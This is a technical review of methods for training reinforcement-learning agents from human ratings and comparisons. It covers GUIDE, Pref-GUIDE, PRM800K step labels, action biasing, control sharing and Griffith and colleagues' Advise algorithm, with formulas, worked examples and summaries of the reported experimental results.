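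Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithms trained agents in bowling and two mazes. In one maze the agent had to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch a moving opponent. In bowling, GUIDE was only slightly better than the same learning algorithm without human ratings. In the mazes, agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher than that algorithm's. Across all 50 trainers, the agents also beat an updated Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

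These results do not isolate the value of the new interface, because the updated Deep TAMER learned from ratings alone, while GUIDE agents also received the task reward and accounted for future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. There is even less evidence about the rating model. Zhang and colleagues inspected its predictions on new sequences and found them sensible, but did not compare it with an agent that continued without ratings after the person left.

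### Pref-GUIDE: comparing instead of predicting

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) matched short clips from GUIDE's rating data that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart. The same person had often rated the matched clips very differently. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding exploration early on and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. The visual comparison does not rule out tiredness or inattention, but the result fits the earlier finding that ratings depend on how the agent has been behaving.

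Regression handles such a change badly. Suppose a trainer rates three kinds of behaviour in a maze, and becomes stricter halfway through:

| Behaviour | Early rating | Late rating | Average, which regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Exploring | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Heading for the treasure | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The trainer preferred exploring to standing still, but the fitted model scores standing still higher because its averages mix ratings from a lenient period with ratings from a strict one.

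Ji and Chen assume that a trainer's standard hardly changes within 5 seconds, which is the time covered by ten consecutive ratings. Within each window they compare every clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs, and label each pair according to which clip had the higher rating. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, they label the pair a tie. They then fit the model with a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

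P(A preferred to B) = exp(Ĥ(A)) / [exp(Ĥ(A)) + exp(Ĥ(B))]

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log P when the trainer preferred A and −log(1 − P) when the trainer preferred B. A tie counts as half a preference for each. If a trainer becomes stricter and lowers all ratings by the same amount, the comparisons stay the same. In the example, the trainer rates exploring above standing still in the early pair and heading for the treasure above exploring in the late pair, so the model learns the right order.

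Adding the same number to every Ĥ leaves the formula's result unchanged, so the fitted scores have no natural zero and do not show whether both clips were bad. The added number matters little to an agent that only picks the action with the highest score, but it can change the best policy for an agent that adds up scores in a task that ends at its goal.

Ji and Chen fitted models to the existing ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers and let the agents continue without human help, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, comparisons beat GUIDE's regression on all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, comparisons did slightly worse than regression in the treasure maze. Comparing ratings within a window corrects for a trainer's changing standards, but not for careless rating throughout.

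A second version addressed this by having the 50 fitted models vote on each pair and training a new model on each clip's share of the votes. It did best on every task with both groups of trainers. In the two mazes, it beat a reward that experts designed by hand. Pooling everyone's data in a single model worked better than voting in bowling but worse in the mazes, where trainers disagreed more about similar clips. Voting requires many people to rate the same task.

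### Ratings in classes

Many rating scales have only a few levels, such as bad, neutral and good. The simplest way to use them is to number the levels and fit the reward model to those numbers by squared error. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with simulated ratings from 1 to 10. This method treats the gap between 1 and 2 as equal to the gap between 9 and 10, although raters may only mean that one clip is better than another.

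Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the classes. Their raters judge whole clips, but the model still gives each action a score, and the predicted rating of a clip is the discounted sum of its scores. At each update, the algorithm draws one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted sum, with 0 for the lowest. With n classes, the loss is the average squared difference between rank and class:

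L = (1/n) Σᵢ (rankᵢ − classᵢ)²

Suppose a bad clip (class 0), a neutral clip (class 1) and a good clip (class 2) have predicted sums of 4.0, 1.5 and 6.0. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. Training raises the neutral clip's sum relative to the bad clip's until the neutral clip ranks higher. The algorithm uses a smoothed version of the rank because an ordinary rank changes only in whole-number jumps, which don't indicate which way to adjust the model.

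Kharyal and colleagues tested the method with eight people, six of whom named artificial intelligence, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field. Seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target and six rated a one-legged hopping robot. Participants could choose how many classes to use and add another if they saw something worse than anything before. The researchers fitted models to 100 ratings from each person for each task.

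People used between 4 and 12 classes and filled them very unevenly, with some putting only one clip in a class. The algorithm draws from every class at every update, so that one clip has as much influence as a class of dozens, and a single careless rating can do lasting damage. The method still beat an older one that sets fixed boundaries between classes. The hopping robot's average return was 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the old, and the arm's was −28 compared with −45.

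Rating a clip takes less effort than rating every action, but each rating then covers many steps, 50 for the arm's clips. The model can learn which steps were good only by comparing clips that have some steps in common.

### PRM800K: people label reasoning steps

For language models, the delay problem disappears, because a person can read a solution line by line and label each line before moving on. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected the best-known set of such labels, PRM800K, at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems with one step per line, and hired labellers marked each step:

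- Neutral means that the step is correct and reasonable, and that its calculations are easy to check.
- Positive means that the step also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative covers everything else.

A correct step can get a negative label if it is hard to check. Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, so that they would accept different ways of reaching it. Before the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers later mixed in more test questions and removed labellers whose work became too poor.

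In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This saved time but left almost no labels for steps after a mistake. After filtering, about 800,000 labels remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated this ten times. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, though 73% of the labelled steps were correct. In a smaller experiment with simulated labels, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful for training as choosing them at random.

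The process reward model is itself a language model, trained as a classifier. After the last token of each step, it predicts the label as if it were the next token. Training maximises the probability of the labels that people chose, which means minimising

L = −Σₜ log P(labelₜ | problem, steps 1 to t)

The score of step t, which serves as Ĥ, is the probability that its label is positive, with neutral counted as positive.

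Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the probability that every step is right. This tends to give lower scores to longer solutions. For example, three steps that each score 0.95 give 0.86, while ten such steps give 0.60. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, and made little difference in their tests.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. When the process reward model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices were correct. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, 72.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whole solutions.

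Those two models learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled instead of humans. The models trained on step labels again did better, whatever the amount of data. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage on primary school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the much smaller number of step labels in that study, since the gap in their own results grew with more data.

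### Step labels without people

Hiring people who can check mathematics is slow and expensive, and most later systems avoid it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common substitute, which Math-Shepherd and MiPS use. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the label:

label of step t = (attempts that reach the right answer) / (all attempts)

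If the model finishes correctly in six of eight attempts from a given step, that step's label is 0.75. This method needs only a known final answer. The label estimates an action value, which is how likely this particular model is to finish correctly from that step, whereas a human labeller judges whether the step itself is right. A correct step therefore gets a low label if the model rarely solves the problem, and a wrong step gets a high one if the model usually corrects it. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 18 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%.

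Some systems mix the two kinds of label. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit, trains its process reward model on PRM800K, Math-Shepherd's labels and another automatically labelled set. The model predicts a plus or a minus after each step. Because its training labels are mixed, its scores reflect partly correctness and partly the chance of success.

More recent systems use labels from other sources. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of logical steps, some with deliberate errors, so the correct label is known from the start. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that other researchers now take step labels from formal verification tools. It adds that for agents acting in the world, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate the action's label from the task's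 outcome.

The remaining option is to have another language model label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents and answer questions from them, uses labels from the model QwQ-32B. When the researchers labelled 50 of the same sequences by hand, they agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's step labels. They also compared its labels with a stronger model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful.

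## Biasing action choice and handing over control

If an agent uses Ĥ only to choose actions and learns from task reward alone, it can gradually reduce the weight β (called annealing) until it acts on its own learned values.

### Guiding the choice or changing the learning

Action biasing adds the weighted score to the action values at the moment of choice:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

Neither β nor Ĥ appears in the update to Q. In control sharing, the agent has probability min(β, 1) of taking the action with the highest Ĥ, and otherwise chooses as it would without a rating model.

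Two alternative methods use the score in learning. The first adds βĤ to the reward. The second, which Knox and Stone call Q augmentation, replaces Q with Q′ = Q + βĤ both when the agent chooses actions and when it learns.

Action biasing and Q augmentation choose actions by the same formula, so they differ only in the update. The learning algorithm SARSA moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The error it corrects is

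r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

With Q augmentation, the error becomes

r + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + β[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)] + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent learns as if it received a bonus whenever it moved from a low-scoring action to a high-scoring one. This bonus has the same form as the potential-based reward in Ng and colleagues' theorem, but with a potential for each state-action pair instead of each state. The left-hand side shows that Q′ follows the ordinary SARSA rule, so if the agent keeps its values in a table and β stays constant, Q augmentation is the same as adding βĤ to every starting value and then learning normally. Experience gradually overwrites the scores in states the agent visits often.

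### The junction again

With the junction's predicted ratings of −0.5, 1.0 and 0.0, action biasing gives these totals, starting from the robot's learned values at β = 0:

| Weight β | Left | Ahead | Right | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Left |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Left |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | Ahead |

A greedy robot turns left until β passes 0.4 and goes ahead at higher values. A robot that chooses by softmax at temperature 1 changes gradually, and its probability of going ahead rises from 0.275 to 0.39 as β increases to 0.4.

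Under control sharing with a probability of 0.3, the greedy robot goes ahead 30% of the time and turns left 70%. The softmax robot multiplies each of its old probabilities by 0.7 and adds 0.3 to the one for going ahead, which gives 0.35 for left, 0.49 for ahead and 0.16 for right.

Control sharing ignores how strongly the two rankings disagree. If turning left were worth 100 instead of 1, action biasing would not change the greedy choice until β reached 66, but control sharing would still send the robot ahead 30% of the time. But because control sharing's weight is a probability, nobody has to convert approval into units of reward. Control sharing also mixes two policies within a single episode. With a probability of 0.3, the rating model has about a 3% chance of making none of ten decisions in a row and about a six in a million chance of making all ten.

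### Eight combinations on the mountain car

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of combining a rating model with SARSA(λ), which spreads each correction back over recent actions. They used the mountain car task and two frozen rating models from their earlier study. Of the 19 trainers' models in that study, one had performed near the middle and the other best. Each agent learned for 500 episodes, and they averaged 30 or more runs per method. Where a method needed a weight, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the best.

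The table compares total reward over all 500 episodes with that of SARSA(λ) alone:

| How Ĥ enters | Does its influence shrink by a factor of 0.98 per episode? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Yes | Best with both models |
| Control sharing, starting at probability 1 | Yes | Second best with both models |
| Added to the reward | Yes | Better with both models |
| Added to Q everywhere | No | Better with both models |
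| Q trained beforehand to match a multiple of Ĥ | No | Not consistently better |
| Bonus for reaching states whose best action scores higher | No | Little effect |
| Extra action that copies the rating model's choice | No | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Ĥ as an extra input feature for Q | No | Worse with both models |

Multiplying the influence by 0.98 after each episode halves it about every 34 episodes. Only 0.03% of the starting influence remained when the last 100 episodes began, yet the successful agents still outperformed SARSA(λ) alone during those episodes. Almost all of them also outperformed SARSA(λ) agents that had trained for 1,000 episodes. The guidance had evidently improved their action values. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than an agent that followed the model alone.

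These results don't fully separate the effect of where the score is used from the effect of how its influence fades. Three of the four best methods used a shrinking weight, and none of the four worst did. Adding the score to the reward alters learning, but it still worked well on this task with a shrinking weight.

The results also depended on the starting values of Q. The optimistic start set them all to 0, which is higher than any true value in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The pessimistic start set them to about −120, roughly a good policy's total reward. SARSA(λ) alone did better with the optimistic start, but almost every combination did better with the pessimistic one. The table shows results for the pessimistic start.

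Suppose the recommended action is really worth −100 and another action −110. If both estimates start at 0, following the rating model lowers only the recommended action's estimate, perhaps to −60. The other action's estimate stays at 0, so the agent chooses it as soon as the bias fades, and has to try it many times to learn that it is worse. If both estimates start at −120, the recommended action's estimate rises towards −100 and the agent keeps choosing it. The pessimistic start also gives some protection against a bad model. If following the model leads to episodes of 300 steps, the recommended actions' estimates fall below −120, leaving the untried actions with higher estimates.

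### A second task and a range of weights

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four best methods and added the cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. They used the pessimistic start throughout, and one of them trained the rating model for cart-pole. A method succeeded fully if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and an agent that only followed the rating model, in both total reward and performance at the end of the run.

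Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded fully on cart pole, but earned significantly less reward than the other two methods. Adding the score to the reward made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight Knox and Stone tried.

The earlier experiment had reported only the best weight for each method, which a user would not know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore compared the methods across a range of weights. They looked at how badly each did at its worst weight, how wide its useful range was and whether the same weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, and neither was clearly better than the other. Q augmentation ranked third, and adding to the reward ranked last.

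The useful weights for action biasing were large. For a later experiment, Knox and Stone chose maximum weights near the upper end of the effective range, 100 for mountain car and 200 for cart pole. At a weight of 100, a difference of 0.1 between two predicted ratings counts as much as ten steps of mountain-car reward. Action biasing can therefore begin with the rating model in almost complete control, and influence actions only slightly once the weight has shrunk.

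Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update to Q. The results on both tasks fit this conclusion, but they come from two small simulations, three rating models and one learning algorithm. The weight for Q augmentation also stayed constant while the weights for the other three methods shrank, which may partly explain its lower results. Najar and Chetouani report that Griffith and colleagues' method, which multiplies the policy by the probability that each action is right, outperformed both leading methods.

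### Biased choices still change what the agent learns

Knox and Stone recommend guiding action choice because it leaves the agent "to learn accurate values from its experience". SARSA, however, learns the values of the behaviour it follows, which includes the bias while β is above zero.

Suppose the robot reaches the junction from a corridor, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9. If it then turns left, the target for the corridor move is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90. If the bias makes it go ahead, the target is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Under control sharing with a probability of 0.3, a greedy robot's targets average 0.74. All three values come from task reward alone, and each is correct for a robot that keeps behaving that way. Q-learning would use 0.90 in every case, because its target takes the highest action value in the next state.

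When the bias ends, the SARSA robot needs new visits to correct its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 visits. Shrinking β slowly gives the values time to adjust. The bias also helps learning, because a robot that goes ahead more often finds out sooner whether 0.4 was too low.

Q-learning avoids the problem with the target, but the bias still determines which experiences it learns from. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this can matter by pairing two deep Q-learning agents on Atari games. The active agent chose every action, and the passive agent trained on the same batches of experience in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two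 agents' greedy choices differed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games.

A passive agent that overrates an action never gets to take it and discover the mistake. Giving the passive agent the active agent's learning targets closed only a small part of the performance gap between them. Ostrovski and colleagues also tried starting the passive agent as a copy of a trained one and updating it with SARSA. It estimated the values of the usual actions well, but sometimes overrated rare ones, and its performance collapsed.

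When control sharing starts at a probability of 1, as in the 2010 experiment, the learner is entirely passive at first. If that probability is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the learner makes about half of the decisions after 34 episodes. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap between passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when half did. Knox and Stone's agents were also less exposed to this problem because they used linear models, which Ostrovski and colleagues found mostly well behaved. For a deep network, it seems safer to give the learner some control from the start.

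### How fast the bias should fade

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) applied action biasing to deep networks, with one network for Q and another for Ĥ. Both started with a weight of 1, and the program multiplied the weight on Ĥ by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. Because the weight falls with each step rather than each episode, the guidance fades after the fewest episodes for agents that get lost. In the paper's maze, the weight halves in about seven episodes for an agent that keeps reaching the 1,000-step limit, and in almost 1,400 for one that finishes each episode in five steps.

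The researchers tested their method on the maze and on a simulated taxi, averaging 30 runs for each condition. Their trainer was a program that rated each move +1 if it reduced the distance to the target and −1 otherwise. The biased agent did better than deep Q-learning alone, Deep TAMER and a Q-learning agent that received the ratings as extra reward. It also kept improving when the ratings stopped after 30 episodes.

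The comparison with extra reward is somewhat unfair to that method, because the agent added raw ratings to its reward without a model to account for delay. That agent beat plain Q-learning when ratings were immediate but lost this advantage when they came up to two steps late. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, calls the improvement slight and questions the simulated trainer, because a formula based on distance lacks the leniency and changing standards of human trainers.

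The best schedule also depends on how good the advice is. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes an agent that learns a separate value function from an adviser's rewards and uses it to bias its choices, with a weight that falls to zero before learning ends. The researchers made the weight decay faster for bad advice than for good advice, which requires knowing beforehand how good the advice is. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and make too little use of good advice.

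The agent can instead set the weight β from its own data. Knox and Stone describe a study by Sridharan, who used action biasing in a simulated football game and raised β when the policies based on Q and Ĥ agreed more. In states where the two policies agree, the bias does not change a greedy agent's action, so the rule can help only if agreement in those states suggests that the rating model is also reliable where they disagree.

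### A weight that follows recent training

A schedule based on time makes little sense when a trainer can step in at any point. For this situation, Knox and Stone designed a weight that rises in the parts of the task where the trainer has recently been active and falls everywhere else:

β = cₛ (e · f) / Σᵢ fᵢ

Here f is a list of features that describe the current state and action, each between 0 and 1. The list e holds one number per feature, called a trace, which records how recently the trainer has trained the agent while that feature was active. The constant cₛ is the maximum weight. At each step with training switched on, the program raises the traces of the active features, up to a limit of 1:

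eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 fᵢ)

At every other step, it multiplies all traces by a constant below 1.

For example, with four features and a maximum weight of 100, five steps of training in a situation with features (1, 0.5, 0, 0) produce traces of (1, 0.5, 0, 0). In that situation, e · f is 1.25 and the features add up to 1.5, so the weight β is 100 × 1.25 / 1.5, or about 83. In a neighbouring situation with features (0, 0.5, 1, 0), β is about 17, and in one with features (0, 0, 0, 1) it is zero. If the trainer then stops for long enough to halve the traces, the weights of 83 and 17 fall to about 42 and 8.

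With action biasing, β can differ between actions in the same state. Control sharing needs a single probability for the whole state, so its features leave out the action. In both cases, the traces record when training took place but not how good it was, so a trainer who has just made a series of mistakes gets as much influence as one who has just rated well.

Knox and Stone tested both methods on the mountain car and cart pole tasks. One of them trained the agent, starting either in the first episode or after 20 or 25 episodes of learning from task reward alone, and continuing for 8 to 16 episodes. Each condition had only three runs because every run needed its own training session of about 8 or 15 minutes.

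Both methods earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone in every condition, though the samples were too small for statistical significance. Even in the weakest case, control sharing on cart pole with late training, the reward was almost twice that of SARSA(λ). Early training gave more total reward than late training.

Knox and Stone also asked whether an agent should discard what it has already learned when a trainer arrives. They compared the two groups over equally long periods, counted from the start of each group's training. The agents that had first learned on their own did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call this conclusive, which is too strong for three runs per condition and a trainer who knew the system. The experiments didn't test a weight that simply shrank with time, so they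 don't show how much the traces contributed.

### When an agent can lose its bias

The 2010 agents did well after their guidance had almost disappeared, but other agents might not. *Action Shaping* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studies when an agent can lose an addition to its actions without performing worse. The agent learns this addition by training on task reward, without a rating model.

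They started with a network that outputs a continuous action, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Its last layer computes the action as a weighted sum of internal features. Chen and colleagues added a second layer that reads the same features, and multiplied its output by a number called a gate:

action = f(base output + gate × added output)

The function f keeps the action within its limits. The gate starts near zero, and training adjusts it along with both layers. In most tasks the gate rose early and then fell, although the researchers had set no schedule for it. On 20 simulated control tasks, deleting the added layer after training lowered normalised return by 0.006 with the learning algorithm TD3 and by 0.001 with SAC.

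This works because the base layer can reproduce the added layer's effect exactly. Suppose there is one feature, with a base weight of 2, an added weight of 1 and a gate of 0.5. The output is 2.5 times the feature. A base weight of 2.5 with the gate at zero gives the same action in every state, and so the same loss. Random noise in training moves the agent between such equivalent settings. The agent tends to drift towards a closed gate, where small changes in the added layer's weights no longer affect the action. Chen and colleagues proved that this drift occurs in a simplified form of training, and their full agents followed the same pattern.

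When the base layer could not reproduce the addition, or could not learn, deleting the added layer was expensive:

| Arrangement | Cost of deleting the added layer (normalised return) |
|---|---|
| Linear layer on shared features | 0.003 |
| Linear layer on its own separate features | 0.22 with TD3, 0.55 with SAC |
| Nonlinear layer on shared features | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| Linear layer on a frozen base | 0.20 with TD3, 0.25 with SAC |

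The last row covers all 20 tasks and the others cover six. With TD3, deleting the layer when its contribution peaked reduced performance by 0.09, compared with 0.02 at the end of training. Chen and colleagues recommend waiting until the contribution has fallen below a tenth of its peak. The method also worked for discrete actions. On 26 Atari games, agents scored slightly higher after the added layer was deleted.

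A bias from a rating model does not meet these conditions. Ĥ is usually a separate network with fixed weights, so the policy's last layer probably cannot reproduce it exactly. Action biasing also does not train Q to match Q + βĤ, because Q's targets come from task reward. The bias therefore needs to be removed on a schedule, and the only way to find out how much performance the agent loses is to test it without the bias.

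Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) studied such a schedule for control sharing in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, with a working but imperfect controller in place of a rating model. At each step, the learner acts if its proposed action has a clearly higher estimated value than any it has proposed so far in the episode. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that falls during the episode, so the controller tends to take over towards the end. Over training, however, this probability rises to 1 and the controller stops acting.

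Bolychev and colleagues recommend giving the learner about 20% of the steps at first, because otherwise almost all the training data would come from the controller. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents benefited from a similar share of their own data. In tests on continuous control tasks, agents trained this way reached their goals more often than those trained by the other methods, including after the controller was removed. The theory allows for some drop in how often the learner reaches the goal after the removal, but sets a lower limit on it. It assumes that the controller already reaches the goal reliably, which a rating model used as the controller may not do.

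### Directions instead of scores for continuous actions

With three possible turns, an agent can calculate Q + βĤ for each and pick the largest. A robot that can head in any direction has infinitely many actions to compare. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, avoid this search by asking the trainer how to improve an action, for example by turning further clockwise. They fit a network φ(s, a) to these answers, so that it predicts a small correction to any action in any state. The agent proposes an action and the network corrects it repeatedly:

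aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

The process stops when the corrections become very small or after a set number of them. If each correction is at most 20°, a heading that is 60° off needs at least three.

To guide learning, the agent uses the corrected actions in every second episode and stops using them after a fixed number of episodes. The learning algorithm stores both kinds of episode and trains on them together. Schiavi and colleagues found by trial that alternating worked well, and it also ensures that the agent chooses its own actions in about half of the episodes.

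The experiments used simulated billiards and a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions, with programs standing in for trainers. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 answers cut the training needed by about a third, while ratings of actions as good or bad took five times as many labels to produce the same reduction. In the navigation task, the agent learned little without guidance, but 350 to 500 answers were enough to teach it. Good-or-bad ratings required almost ten times as many labels, while 50 to 100 demonstrations of the right action were enough. A hand-written rule to walk towards the goal did about as well as the demonstrations, so this task is weak evidence that an agent needs a person's guidance.

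The researchers also gave 500 answers themselves, in less than 40 minutes, and used them to train a navigation policy in simulation. A real robot then followed this policy through several obstacle courses with few collisions. They report no success rates or comparison for this trial.

The same network can also permanently correct a finished policy. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%. Corrections learned from 500 answers, limited to a total of 60° per action, raised it to 82%. In a very different building, the uncorrected policy succeeded 68% of the time. Corrections of up to 60° lowered this to 65%, and corrections of up to 180° lowered it to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program with the same 180° limit reached 93% success, so large corrections could have helped, but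 the network had not learned the right ones.

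## Multiplying the policy by the probability that an action is right

Action biasing requires finding the weight β by trial, and a value that works on one task may fail on another. If each rating is either "right" or "wrong", the weight can instead be calculated from how often the trainer's ratings are correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) derived the formula in *Policy Shaping* and used it to build an algorithm called Advise. Advise does not change the task reward, so Bahrpeyma classes it as guidance on the policy rather than added reward.

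### From labels to a weight

Suppose each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others, and exactly one action in each state is right. Before any labels arrive, every action in a state is equally likely to be right.

If action a is the right one, each "right" label on it is correct and has probability C, while each "wrong" label on it is a mistake and has probability 1 − C. For every other action, it is the other way round. With n⁺ and n⁻ for the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, the probability of seeing all these labels is

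C^n⁺(a) (1 − C)^n⁻(a) × Πⱼ≠ₐ (1 − C)^n⁺(j) C^n⁻(j)

Dividing this by Πⱼ (1 − C)^n⁺(j) C^n⁻(j), taken over all actions including a, changes nothing important, because that product is the same whichever action is right. Everything about the other actions cancels, and what remains is the feedback policy:

π_F(a | s) ∝ (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s, a)

Here Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The same formula can be written as

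π_F(a | s) ∝ exp(βΔ(s, a)), with β = log(C/(1 − C))

This is exponential weighting, where an action's score is its number of positive labels minus its number of negative labels. The weight on that score is 0 for a trainer who guesses (C = 0.5), 0.85 at C = 0.7, 1.39 at C = 0.8 and 2.20 at C = 0.9. The weight is negative when C is below 0.5, so praise from a trainer who is usually wrong makes the action less likely.

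For three actions with Δ = (2, 0, −1) and C = 0.8, each extra label multiplies an action's odds by 4, and the feedback policy gives the actions probabilities of about 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. If C is 0.55 instead, each extra label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and the probabilities become about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

Griffith and colleagues also give a formula for states in which any number of actions may be right:

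P(a is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

At C = 0.8, the three actions score 0.94, 0.5 and 0.2. Praise has much less effect here, because an unlabelled action already scores 0.5 and no action can score more than 1. Under the single-action assumption, a "right" label for one action is also evidence against all the others. In their published NeurIPS exchange with reviewers, Griffith and colleagues gave this as their reason for the assumption. They added that if a trainer approves of several actions, all of them will still become more likely than the rest, but more slowly.

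### Combining the labels with the learner's own policy

Advise multiplies the feedback policy by the policy the agent has learned from task reward, π_R, and rescales the result:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × π_F(a | s)

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence that are independent once the right action is given. Suppose the trainer of the robot at the junction has called going ahead "right" twice and turning left "wrong" once:

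| | Left | Ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's softmax policy | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Lead in labels, Δ | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Combined policy, C = 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Combined policy, C = 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

If the learner uses a softmax with temperature τ, the combined policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ + βΔ). Adding τβΔ to the action values gives the same probabilities, so in this case Advise is action biasing with a calculated weight.

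Griffith and colleagues used a different learner, Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action's value. It repeatedly draws one value per action from these distributions. An action's probability in π_R is the share of draws in which its value is the highest. As experience narrows the distributions, π_R puts more of its probability on one action and can outweigh a fixed number of labels, so the labels' influence fades without a schedule for reducing it.

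One reviewer objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the distributions already reflect reliability, since π_F is almost uniform when C is close to 0.5. That is true as long as both distributions are well calibrated. The one from Bayesian Q-learning is not, because its uncertainty shrinks too quickly, and Griffith and colleagues had to tune an extra parameter by hand for each game to slow this down.

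Multiplication also works for agents that learn by policy gradient. These methods require the agent to draw its actions from the policy it is learning, which normally rules out outside guidance. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) builds the product into the learning method, so an adviser can influence actions without preventing convergence.

### Tests on Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning and −500 for losing. The trainer was a program with access to the right action for every state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off all but one to satisfy the assumption that each state has a single right action.

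The experiments varied how often the trainer gave a label and how often the labels were correct, with 500 runs of 300 episodes for each combination. The table shows total reward relative to Bayesian Q-learning alone, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. Zero means the labels made no difference, and a negative score means they lowered the reward.

| Method | All actions labelled, 100% correct | 10% labelled, 100% correct | All labelled, 55% correct | 50% labelled, 80% correct |
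|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Added to the reward | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons and never fell clearly below zero. Action biasing clearly won one comparison, by 0.25 to 0.13 in Pac-Man with half the actions labelled. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the labels too much influence, but that labels were frequent enough for the extra push towards the goal to help.

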